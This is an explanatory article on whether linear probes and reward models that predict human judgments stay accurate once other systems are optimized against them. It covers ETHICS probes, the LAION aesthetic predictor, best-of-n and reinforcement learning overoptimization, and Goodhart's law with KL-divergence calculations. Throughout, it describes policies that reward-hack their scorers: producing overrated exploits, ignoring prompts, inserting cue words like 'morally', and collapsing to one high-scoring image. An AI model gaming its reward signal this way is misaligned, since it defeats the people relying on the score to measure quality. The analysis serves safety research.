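# Do accurate probes for human evaluative judgments survive being optimized against?

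## Probes, held-out accuracy and optimization

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from the internal features of a larger model trained for another purpose. Researchers first built probes to find out what a network represents. When the property is a human verdict, such as whether people will find a situation pleasant or prefer one answer to another, the probe also produces a number that rises with predicted approval. Engineers can select or train another system to maximize that number. Such probes often predict human verdicts well on examples that weren't used to fit them, but it is less clear whether their predictions stay accurate once another system is optimized for high scores.

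For the ETHICS dataset, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, asked crowdworkers to write pairs of short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. In one pair, somebody bites into either a tempting apple that turns out to be sour or a tempting Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. The apple ranks higher. There are about 23,000 such pairs. Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, ran the scenarios through language models that had not been trained on these comparisons. One of the models, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, turns a scenario into a vector $h$ of 1,536 numbers. They normalized the vectors, compressed them to as many as 300 principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most), and fitted a logistic regression to the difference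 between the two vectors in each pair. These steps are all linear, so apart from a threshold they are equivalent to one weight vector $w$, and a scenario's score is $w\cdot h$. The best version agreed with the human ranking on about 82% of test pairs.

For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe computes

$$P(\text{yes}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $b$ is a constant and the logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a comparison between A and B, the probability depends on the difference between the scores:

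$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma(w\cdot h_A-w\cdot h_B).$$

The constant cancels out. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the probe means choosing the $w$ that makes people's verdicts as probable as possible. The pairwise formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it is also the standard one for training chatbots on human feedback, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

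Training the probe changes only $w$ and $b$. The large model's weights stay fixed, which is why researchers call its activations frozen features. *How to Probe* (2025) describes the output of such a probe as a simple linear combination of these features. A reward model, the usual scorer for chatbots, has a similar last step, but it is a whole language model trained on human comparisons to give each answer a single score. Its training therefore changes the features as well as the weights in the last step.

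Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and required that measuring never influence the model. Using a probe's reading as a reward breaks this condition, because the reading then helps determine which outputs the model produces.

### What held-out accuracy measures

A probe with enough weights can memorize its training labels, so researchers test it on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that weren't used to fit it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when transplanted into a run without any reasoning. States from the same chain of reasoning closely resemble each other, so the paper splits the questions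 into five groups and scores each group with a probe fitted on the other four. This ensures that no probe is tested on states from a chain used to fit it. The paper also reports AUC instead of plain accuracy, because only 17% of the states were positive in one of its two models, and a classifier that always answered "no" would have been right 83% of the time.

AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly drawn positive example above a randomly drawn negative one. It is short for "area under the curve" because this probability equals the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the decision threshold changes. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

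Suppose people called three scenarios pleasant, and the probe gives them raw scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. They called three others unpleasant, and those score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes nine pairs of one pleasant and one unpleasant scenario. The scenarios at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three unpleasant ones, which gives six correct pairs. The one at 0.4 scores higher than those at 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.6, which adds two more. The AUC is the fraction of pairs that are correct, which is 8/9, or about 0.89.

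If the top score rises from 0.9 to 900, the AUC is still 8/9, because no pair has changed order. The same is true of any other change that preserves the order, so a high AUC doesn't limit how large a score can get or how badly it can overstate the quality of what it measures. This matters a good deal when a system searches for the largest available score, but hardly at all when someone is sorting examples into pleasant and unpleasant.

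The AUC also depends on which examples the tester draws. Suppose the tester keeps the same probe and the same three pleasant scenarios but picks unpleasant ones that are harder to tell apart from them, with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The probe then ranks only five of the nine pairs correctly, and the AUC falls to 0.56. Statisticians call the make-up of a sample its case mix, and *Model-Based ROC Curve*, a paper on validating risk-prediction models, offers a way to separate the effect of case mix from that of a badly calibrated model. Case mix can have a large effect, as ETHICS shows. Hendrycks and colleagues built a second, harder test set by filtering out examples that superficial cues give away. On the pleasantness task, the accuracy of their fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, was 74.6% on the first test set and 49.1% on the harder one, which is about chance.

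So an accuracy figure describes a probe together with a source of examples. Optimization swaps in a new source.

### From measuring to optimizing

People can use the same scorer in ways that differ a lot in how strongly they optimize against it. (A scorer here is any learned predictor of human judgment whose output is used for selection or training.) The aesthetic predictor from LAION, an organization that publishes open image datasets, has been used in most of these ways, and it is strictly a linear probe of human judgment. For the early version, people rated how good 4,000 images looked from 0 to 10, and LAION fitted a linear model to the images' CLIP embeddings, the vectors that a pretrained image-and-text model assigns to them. The version that later experiments optimize was trained on 176,000 ratings. It is also linear, though its code can look like a deeper network. IQA-PyTorch's *Source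 code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* shows five linear layers with the nonlinear steps between them switched off, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

The mildest use of the predictor is to measure images, since a wrong score does not change the image. LAION ran it over a collection of five billion images and published the scores.

The next use is filtering, as when LAION kept the 120 million images that scored above 7 to train image generators. The predictor's errors now affect the training set, since overrated images get in and underrated ones stay out. But a filter can only pick from existing images, and nobody made those to score well on the predictor.

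In best-of-n sampling, a model produces n outputs and the scorer picks the one with the highest score. The policy is the model whose outputs are scored for selection or training, and the base distribution is what it produces before any optimization. Optimization pressure grows with n. The better of two answers is usually ordinary, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tried n as large as 60,000, where the winner is necessarily an extreme case. Scorers that read hidden states are already used this way for text. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites SWIFT, which ranks candidates by a reward extracted from a language model's internal states.

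Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates outputs, the scorer rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The updated policy then generates the next outputs. After many rounds, it can produce outputs that the original model would almost never have produced. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion this way, using the LAION predictor as the reward and the names of 45 common animals as prompts. During training, the generator's outputs changed from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings.

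Reinforcement learning needs only the score of each output. Because the LAION predictor is differentiable, one can also compute its gradient, which gives the small change to an image that would raise the score fastest, and carry it back through the generating process to update the policy's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) did this and raised the predictor's scores more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning of Black and colleagues. The images improved at first, but the generator later collapsed into producing nearly the same high-scoring picture over and over. The gradient can also be used to change the input while the weights stay fixed. DOODL, an earlier method that Clark and colleagues describe, adjusts the random noise from which a picture starts. Of these uses, following the gradient optimizes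 hardest against a scorer, because it exploits the scorer's exact shape and avoids changes that don't affect the score.

Researchers generally measure how far a policy has moved by its KL divergence from the base distribution. This is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable an output is under the optimized policy than under the base distribution, averaged over the optimized policy's outputs and expressed in nats. If a policy produces only outputs that make up one tenth of the base distribution's probability, and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged, each becomes ten times more probable and the divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and about 10 nats for 60,000. Aouad and colleagues cap the divergence at K nats and have the policy maximize its predicted reward within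 that limit.

These figures do not transfer well between methods. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. They also point out that a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without adding any optimization.

A policy can move far in KL divergence without improving, so experimenters also need an independent measure of true quality, meaning whatever the scorer stands in for. They can ask people, run an exact checker such as a test suite for code, or use a stronger judge that they trust. Human labels were too expensive at the scale Gao and colleagues needed, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and trained smaller ones to imitate it.

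Overoptimization is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The score often rises faster than true quality while both are still improving, so a widening gap alone does not show overoptimization. Stopping optimization at that point would forgo real improvement.

An exploit is an output of low true quality that the scorer rates highly. The LAION predictor has an obvious weakness to exploit, because it receives only the image's embedding, not the prompt, and so doesn't penalize an attractive picture for showing the wrong animal. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that images that disregard the prompt do tend to score well. The experiments needed a separate vision-language model to check whether the requested subject was in the picture.

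### Three separate questions

Three claims about a probe each need their own evidence: that it is accurate, that it captures what people want, and that it is safe to optimize.

Held-out accuracy bears on whether the probe predicts the label, for examples drawn the way the test set was.

Whether a label reflects what people value depends on how it was made. Hendrycks and colleagues told workers to rank scenarios from the perspective of a typical person from the US, and threw out sets on which a second group of workers substantially disagreed. Freire and colleagues write that a single number for pleasantness may miss long-term effects and the variety of people's emotional responses. A probe could reproduce these labels perfectly and still have the same omissions.

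A probe survives optimization if it stays accurate on outputs selected for their high scores. Hendrycks and colleagues report errors that such selection could exploit, although their scorer was a whole fine-tuned network (RoBERTa-large), not a probe on frozen features. It gave "My cup is half full" a utility of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a utility of −1.7. Winning 100,000 dollars scored 15.2, winning 101,000 dollars 14.9, and winning 101,101 dollars only 11.5. Such errors may barely lower accuracy on a test set where these comparisons are rare. But a system rewarded by this function could gain 1.9 points by rewording the sentence about the cup, and would score higher by reporting the smaller prize. Hendrycks and colleagues left robustness to adversarial examples and to shifts in the data for future work.

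With real results, it can be hard to tell whether the problem lies in the labels or the predictor. Black and colleagues mention that the images with the highest human ratings in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork. The drift towards drawings may therefore reflect what the raters liked, in which case any problem is with the labels. Or people might rate those particular drawings poorly, in which case the predictor failed on outputs it helped to select. Only new human ratings of the optimized images could settle it. The collapse that Clark and colleagues saw looks like a clearer failure, but the labels are partly at fault there too, because the predictor scores each image separately and so can't penalize images for looking alike.

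## How well pretrained features predict human judgments

In some language models, a single direction in the features matches people's judgments fairly well. This was already true of BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words in English books and Wikipedia, without any moral labels. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a "moral direction" in BERT's sentence embeddings. They took verbs that earlier work had marked as positive, neutral or negative, such as "help", "lie" and "steal", put each one into questions like "Should I lie?", and averaged the embeddings over several phrasings. The moral direction is the first principal component of these averages, and an action's moral score is its position along that direction.

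They then asked 29 students and, in a second study, 234 crowdworkers 117 yes-or-no questions about actions. The model's scores correlated with the share of "yes" answers at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the crowdworkers. The scores run from −1 to 1 and depend on more than the verb, since "killing people" gets −1.0 and "killing time" gets 0.4. On 966 pairs of statements from the commonsense-morality part of ETHICS, the direction identified the more acceptable statement 84% of the time without using that dataset's training labels.

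The result still depended on human judgment in choosing the verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues drew the verbs at random, the first component correlated with people's answers only moderately or not at all. The direction also makes some odd mistakes. For example, it scores eating meat at −0.6, the same as stealing, while the students were evenly split on eating meat and most of the crowdworkers approved of it.

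They also used the direction as a filter while GPT-2 was writing, removing candidate next words that would have brought the text's score below zero. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the probability that at least one of ten continuations was toxic fell from 71% to 31%, according to a separate toxicity score. So the direction was useful as a filter, where nothing was pushing GPT-2 towards text that the direction scores wrongly.

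Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, applied a similar method to the pleasantness comparisons in ETHICS. This was the first report of the study whose 300-component probe reached 82%. In this report, they used only the first principal component of the ada-002 embeddings, so they needed the labels for little more than determining which direction along it was more pleasant. The method reached 73.7% accuracy on the test pairs, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large fine-tuned on the whole training set.

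They tried seven prompts, from the bare scenario to "How pleasant is the following scenario?", and the best prompt differed from model to model. Components of the differences between two embeddings gave the 73.7%, while the best result from components of single embeddings was 68.4%. The later paper by Freire and colleagues instead reports 73.9% for bare scenarios embedded singly, and finds only a small advantage for differences. Most of the further gain came with the first 10 to 50 components. With 300 components, the probe matched ALBERT-xxlarge, the best fine-tuned model that Hendrycks and colleagues had tested, at 81.9%. But ada-002 is a newer model, so this doesn't show that probing is as good as fine-tuning when both start from the same network.

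Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline that averages the vectors of the words in each scenario, ignoring word order. It scored 67.9%, about three quarters of the way from chance (50%) to 73.7%. On the harder test set it scored 42.6%, below chance, because the filtering had left a larger share of pairs with misleading wording. Freire and colleagues' figures come from the ordinary test set.

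### Valence and values in newer models

More recent work has mostly looked at valence, the psychologists' term for how positive or negative something feels. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) finds a valence axis without any positive or negative labels. Radwan runs about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine categories, such as anger, joy and a neutral baseline, through a frozen model, averages the hidden states within each category, and takes the first principal component of the nine averages. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this axis separates positive from negative sentences in film reviews with an AUC of 0.772. A linear probe fitted to 6,920 labelled sentences reaches 0.828.

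Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller gap with Qwen3-4B in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, at 0.832 against 0.837 for a supervised probe. Both figures leave room for improvement, since a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another reaches 0.912 on the same sentences without any sentiment labels.

The axes also correlate with people's ratings of other material. For images, Radwan reports a correlation of 0.64 with crowdworkers' valence ratings, and Radwan and colleagues report 0.87. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) finds correlations that peak between 0.72 and 0.83 in two more open models. The axis in that paper depends on the source of the stories, and those written by Google's Gemma gave cleaner directions in both models. Such an axis may therefore partly reflect writing style.

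Radwan reports that a classifier fitted only to text labels reads sentiment from images with an AUC of 0.961, from sounds with 0.764 and from recordings of brain activity with 0.828. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because each encoder has its own axis and only a logistic function with a slope and an offset carries over from text. If the slope is positive, the function keeps the scores in the same order and so can't change the AUC. The 0.961 therefore measures how well the image axis already ranked images by sentiment. The recipe for finding an axis also carries over, but it failed on the brain recordings, where it put joy and fear on the same side and gave an AUC of 0.512. Radwan had to fit that axis to labels.

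The recipe can fail on text too. When the nine emotion words replaced the paragraphs, the AUC in Llama-3 was 0.50. In Qwen3-8B, the axis was at chance halfway through the network and reached 0.787 only near the end. Anyone using such an axis as a scorer needs some labelled data to find out whether it works.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested a different kind of transfer, from abstract to concrete text. In six models, they fitted linear probes to general descriptions of ten values, such as courage and equality. The probes then responded more strongly to stories and decisions that involved the matching value than to others. Some stories don't name the value, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found, which never uses the word "curiosity". This makes it less likely that the probes relied only on keywords. But GPT-4o wrote the descriptions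 and scored their relevance, so the probes predict another model's interpretation of the text. They also measure whether a value is present, not whether people approve.

### High accuracy without the concept

The simplest way for a probe to score well without detecting the concept is to rely on cue words. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, gave Gemma-2-9B a game in which one choice came with a stated amount of pain or pleasure. Linear probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts with an AUC of 1.00, starting in the first layers. They fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, and they warn against reading much into the result because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.741. Even that baseline seems too low, since the templates swap "pain" for "pleasure" and counting either word would separate the two groups perfectly.

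In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tried to separate three things that a "moral" component might respond to: moral content, judgment by any norm, and the word "morally". They studied the internal components of 14 models, not probes fitted to human labels, but a probe reads the same hidden states and could confuse the same three things.

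Some of these parts were features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state into a few pieces from a large learned set. In one small Llama model, 91 features seemed to separate moral prompts from neutral ones. Their mean activation was 0.150 on moral prompts, which ended in "morally", and 0.001 on neutral prompts. Changing the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally" raised the activation to 0.096, and changing the last word of the moral prompts to "typically" lowered it to 0.007. A probe built on these features would have appeared to detect moral content, but it would mostly have detected the word "morally".

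The attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, gave a different result. Liga and colleagues tested them on new pairs of short phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, keeping the 227 pairs on which five annotators broadly agreed. The heads that shape a model's moral verdicts still did so when the word "morally" was absent, but they influenced judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence about as much as moral ones. The ratio between their effects on non-moral and moral judgments was 1.00 with the word and 0.90 without it. A probe for moral approval may therefore detect goodness of any kind, and a system that it rewards could gain by being tasteful instead of decent. The models do contain the information needed to tell these kinds apart, since they favoured the annotators' answer 81 to 92% of the time when asked which standard was at stake.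 Whether a probe uses that information depends on whether its training labels require it to make the distinction.

A probe might also be accurate because it has memorized its labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and fitted the same kind of probe to those labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe got 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its selectivity would be 5 points, and we could infer little about the features from its 90% accuracy.

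Linear probes have less capacity to memorize than deeper probes, but Leask and Al Moubayed note that they can still lack selectivity and exploit spurious correlations. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) applies a related check to valence probes, using labels from native speakers of each language. It measures how much data a probe needs to become accurate, on the grounds that a probe should need few examples to learn a property the features encode plainly.

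A probe that relies on the word "morally" would pass both checks, because it does no better than chance on random labels and needs few examples. Detecting this reliance requires pairs of texts in which the word stays the same while the verdict changes, or the reverse.

Another objection, which Yonatan Belinkov raises in a 2022 review of probing, is that a model may not use the information a probe extracts. Radwan tested this by deleting the valence axis from the hidden states of three models as they classified film reviews. Their accuracy fell by 5.5 to 37.2 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by less than one point on average. So the models do use the axis, at least for sentiment. When a probe is used to score outputs, though, this matters less than whether its scores stay accurate on new ones.

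Similarly, a probe that predicts preferences could be detecting a description, such as that a task involves mathematics, or an evaluation, such as that the task is good. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues found a way to tell the difference in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). Their probes predict which tasks a language model will choose to do, so the preferences are the model's, not people's.

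In one study, Gemma-3-27B chose between pairs of tasks. Its choices were converted into a utility for each task, and a linear probe was fitted to predict the utilities. The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 on held-out tasks and at 0.83 on topics that were missing from the training data. For Qwen-3.5-122B, the corresponding correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. Topic therefore accounts for some of the probes' accuracy, but not most of it.

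Gilg and colleagues then told Gemma to play an evil character, to change how it evaluated the same tasks. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless versions of the same tasks when Gemma was in its normal role, and 1.15 points above them when it was in the evil role. They also fitted a second probe to the features of a text encoder, which represent what the conversation contains but not how Gemma evaluates it. That probe scored the harmful tasks lower in both roles.

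This is good evidence that the direction is evaluative, but the same sensitivity would be a fault in a probe meant to predict human judgments. People don't come to like a harmful task because a model has started to play a villain, so a probe whose scores reverse with the role would give wrong scores just when the model began to misbehave. The test could still be adapted to human judgments by collecting pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two but get opposite verdicts from people, and pairs that differ a great deal but get the same verdict, then checking whether the probe's scores follow the verdicts.

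### The hope for a simple readout

The idea of using a recognizer of human approval as a goal predates these studies. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building these recognizers into more intelligent machines as the source of their rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied that a powerful machine with this reward might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

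Hibbard thought this assumed an absurdly poor recognizer. He answered that anyone who could build such a powerful machine could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and humans don't mistake tiny pictures for happy people. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky responded that many different rules sort the same training examples correctly but give different answers on cases unlike anything in the data. A powerful optimizer can create such cases. In effect, the two disagree about whether a recognizer's accuracy on cases that people can collect tells us enough about its accuracy on cases that a machine might produce.

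John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* gives a reason a learner might settle on the right rule anyway. A network trained only to predict the world often develops a simple internal representation of a concept like "tree", perhaps a single neuron or direction. Wentworth argues that this happens because such concepts summarize the information that is relevant to things far away and leave out other details. He gives about a 70% chance that human values would also be represented simply for this reason.

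Labels from people are a proxy for their values. But if the network already represents the values themselves, the easiest way to predict the labels may be to use that representation. The system would then be using human values as "a proxy for our proxy". For this to work, the labels must be accurate enough to identify the values, yet too noisy for the system to work out how the labelling was done and predict that instead. Wentworth says it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He gives this step a 10 to 20% chance of success, and the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term. If he is right about the conditions, higher accuracy isn't always an improvement, since the last few percentage points may come from learning the raters' habits.

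A linear probe seems well suited to this hope because its features are frozen. Training on the labels can't create a new feature that captures the raters' quirks. It can only weight existing features, which seems to leave little room for error. The one-component ETHICS probe is close to the extreme case.

But a probe with so few weights can't correct the features' mistakes either. The component that put joy and fear on the same side and BERT's low score for eating meat were both errors in the features before any labels were used. A probe with more weights can correct more of these errors, but it can also fit more of the raters' habits wherever the features represent them. In either case, the argument covers only how the labels can shape the probe and doesn't limit which inputs an optimizer can try.

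Experiments on natural shift, meaning changes in the data that nobody designed to fool the model, give the hope some support. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared linear probes with full fine-tuning on image classification. Fine-tuning did better on test images like those in the training set but could do worse than a linear probe under large shifts.

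Kumar and colleagues trace this to fine-tuning changing the features and the last layer at the same time. The features change for inputs that resemble the training data but stay much the same for other inputs, so the last layer no longer fits the unfamiliar ones. They prove that, if the pretrained features are good, fine-tuning does worse than probing in directions that the training data doesn't cover. Their best method, which fits a probe first and fine-tunes from there, beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1% on familiar data and by 10% on shifted data.

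This is a point in favour of a probe over a fully trained reward model, but natural shifts don't tend to concentrate on a probe's errors. Optimization does, because it selects outputs with high scores, whether they are good or just overrated. Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to mislead a model, are the extreme case.

Held-out accuracy measures a probe's average performance precisely, but it can easily miss rare errors. With the 4,808 pairs in the ordinary ETHICS test, sampling error in a figure of 82% is only about one percentage point either way. Suppose, though, that a probe wildly overrates one kind of output, which makes up one in 100,000 of what a model produces. About 95% of the time, a random test sample of 4,808 outputs would contain no example of it, and the fault would not affect the measured accuracy. A best-of-n search over 60,000 outputs would include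 at least one example about 45% of the time, and would then select one because the probe scores it highest.

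## What theory says about accuracy under optimization

How much selection a probe can withstand depends on how common its exploits are. Suppose half of a policy's base outputs are good and half are bad, and a probe separates them with an AUC of 0.95. Now suppose 1 in 10,000 of the policy's outputs is also an exploit, a bad output that the probe scores higher than any other kind.

One in 5,000 bad outputs is an exploit, and each exploit outscores every good output. The exploits lower the AUC by about 0.95/5,000, or 0.0002. An AUC measured on 2,000 outputs has a sampling error of around 0.005, 25 times that reduction. A test set of that size contains 0.2 exploits on average.

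If exploits make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the base outputs, best-of-n selects one with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For $\varepsilon=1/10{,}000$, the probability that the winner is an exploit is 0.16% with 16 samples, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. If the winner is otherwise nearly always good, selecting from 16 samples works very well, and selecting from 1,000 still gives a good output about nine times out of ten. At about 7,000 samples, half the winners are exploits, so selection is no better than drawing a single output at random, and with more samples it is worse. The probe and its AUC on base outputs are the same throughout.

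### What exploits cost in KL divergence

The formula that Gao and colleagues use for the KL divergence of best-of-n, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 8.2 for 10,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the model has two equally likely outputs. Even if it always produces the better one, that output is only twice as probable as before, so the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is normal for long texts.

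Exploits limit the divergence in a similar way. A policy that produces only exploits makes each one 10,000 times more probable, so its divergence is $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats. If the exploits tie for the top score, best-of-n levels off at this value. With 60,000 samples, the true divergence is 9.2 nats, while the formula gives 10.0.

A policy can also go part of the way. If it produces exploits a fraction $\alpha$ of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is

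$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Producing exploits half of the time requires a KL divergence of 3.9 nats, and producing them a quarter of the time requires 1.7. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.8 nats but selects an exploit only about once in 600 tries. So we can infer little from a limit on KL divergence about how often a policy exploits the scorer unless we also know which outputs the policy has made more likely.

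Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty of $\beta$ for each nat of divergence from the reward. The policy that maximizes the reward $r$ minus this penalty has a simple form, which Beirami and colleagues also give:

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Every $\beta$ of extra reward multiplies an output's relative probability by $e$, or about 2.7. Suppose all ordinary outputs get the same reward. If the exploits' advantage is $5\beta$, they become 148 times more probable relative to the rest and make up 1.5% of the policy's outputs. With an advantage of $10\beta$, the factor is about 22,000 and their share is 69%. With $15\beta$, their share is 99.7%. Halving $\beta$ can therefore turn a policy whose outputs looked fine into one that produces mostly exploits.

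It therefore matters whether the reward is the probe's probability or its logit, the raw score $w\cdot h+b$ before the logistic function. The probability can't exceed 1, so an exploit can beat an ordinary output with a probability of 0.5 by at most 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$ this is $5\beta$, and the exploits' share stays at 1.5% or less however high their logits are. The logit has no upper limit. If ordinary outputs have a logit of 0, setting $\beta=4$ holds exploits with a logit of 20 to the same 1.5%, but exploits with a logit of 60 would make up nearly all outputs.

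Using the probability shrinks the reward differences between high-scoring outputs, because the logistic function is nearly flat at the top. An output with a logit of 5 gets 0.993 and one with a logit of 3 gets 0.953, so the policy gets little extra reward for producing the better one. Using the probability makes no difference to best-of-n, because the logistic function doesn't change the order of the scores.

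The logit on frozen features is also bounded if the feature vectors all have length 1, because $w\cdot h$ then can't exceed the length of $w$. But this limit can be far outside the usual range of scores. For vectors of 1,536 numbers spread evenly in all directions, it would be 39 standard deviations above the average score.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four forms, and a probe is vulnerable to all of them.

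In the regressional form, the score is the true quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happens to raise it. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an output that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average in quality. Any imperfect measure has this gap, but it isn't very dangerous, since higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount the scores. In this example, that means halving each score's distance from the average, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

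In the extremal form, which includes the rare exploits above, selection leads to outputs unlike those used to check the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons the measure may fail there. The first is that a simple model may fit well in the observed range and badly outside it, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, and a linear probe is about as simple as a model can be. The second is that the relationship between the measure and its target may itself change, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate, since behaviour may change sharply with little warning.

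The causal form occurs when someone intervenes on something that only correlates with the goal. For example, a teacher who alters test scores raises them without teaching anybody. A policy could similarly exploit the features that responded to the word "morally" in the small Llama model by adding the word without changing the content.

The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals. One version is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Reinforcement learning on a probe is similar, because the designer rewards another system according to the probe's score, and that system searches for ways to raise it.

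Errors on held-out examples give a fair estimate of the regressional effect because those examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The other three effects depend on outputs, or ways of producing them, that the test set may not include.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether noise stays harmless under strong selection depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ as $t$ grows. Normal distributions are light-tailed, and financial returns are an example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

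Their main theorem is that if the score is heavy-tailed on base outputs, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs such a policy by making outputs that score above $t$ occur with probability $c/t$. These outputs contribute at least $c$ to the average, and the KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows.

For example, suppose an output from the original policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original, and its average score is more than 10 points higher. Scores above a million occur once in $10^{18}$ outputs. Producing them once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by more than 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, both divergences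 would be about 10 nats.

The heavy-tailed policies score extremely well, but nearly all their outputs are ordinary. If errors cause the high scores and quality itself is light-tailed, average quality stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which might still improve quality.

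They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as the penalty $\beta$ goes to zero. Similar results hold for a simpler kind of optimization that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. With a heavy-tailed error, the most likely way to pass a very high threshold is a single enormous error, so passing it is no evidence of quality. If the error's tail is light enough, an output needs some quality to pass.

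El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the effect of optimization depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, which makes heavy-tailed error unlikely for that model, at least on the kind of text people would see. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

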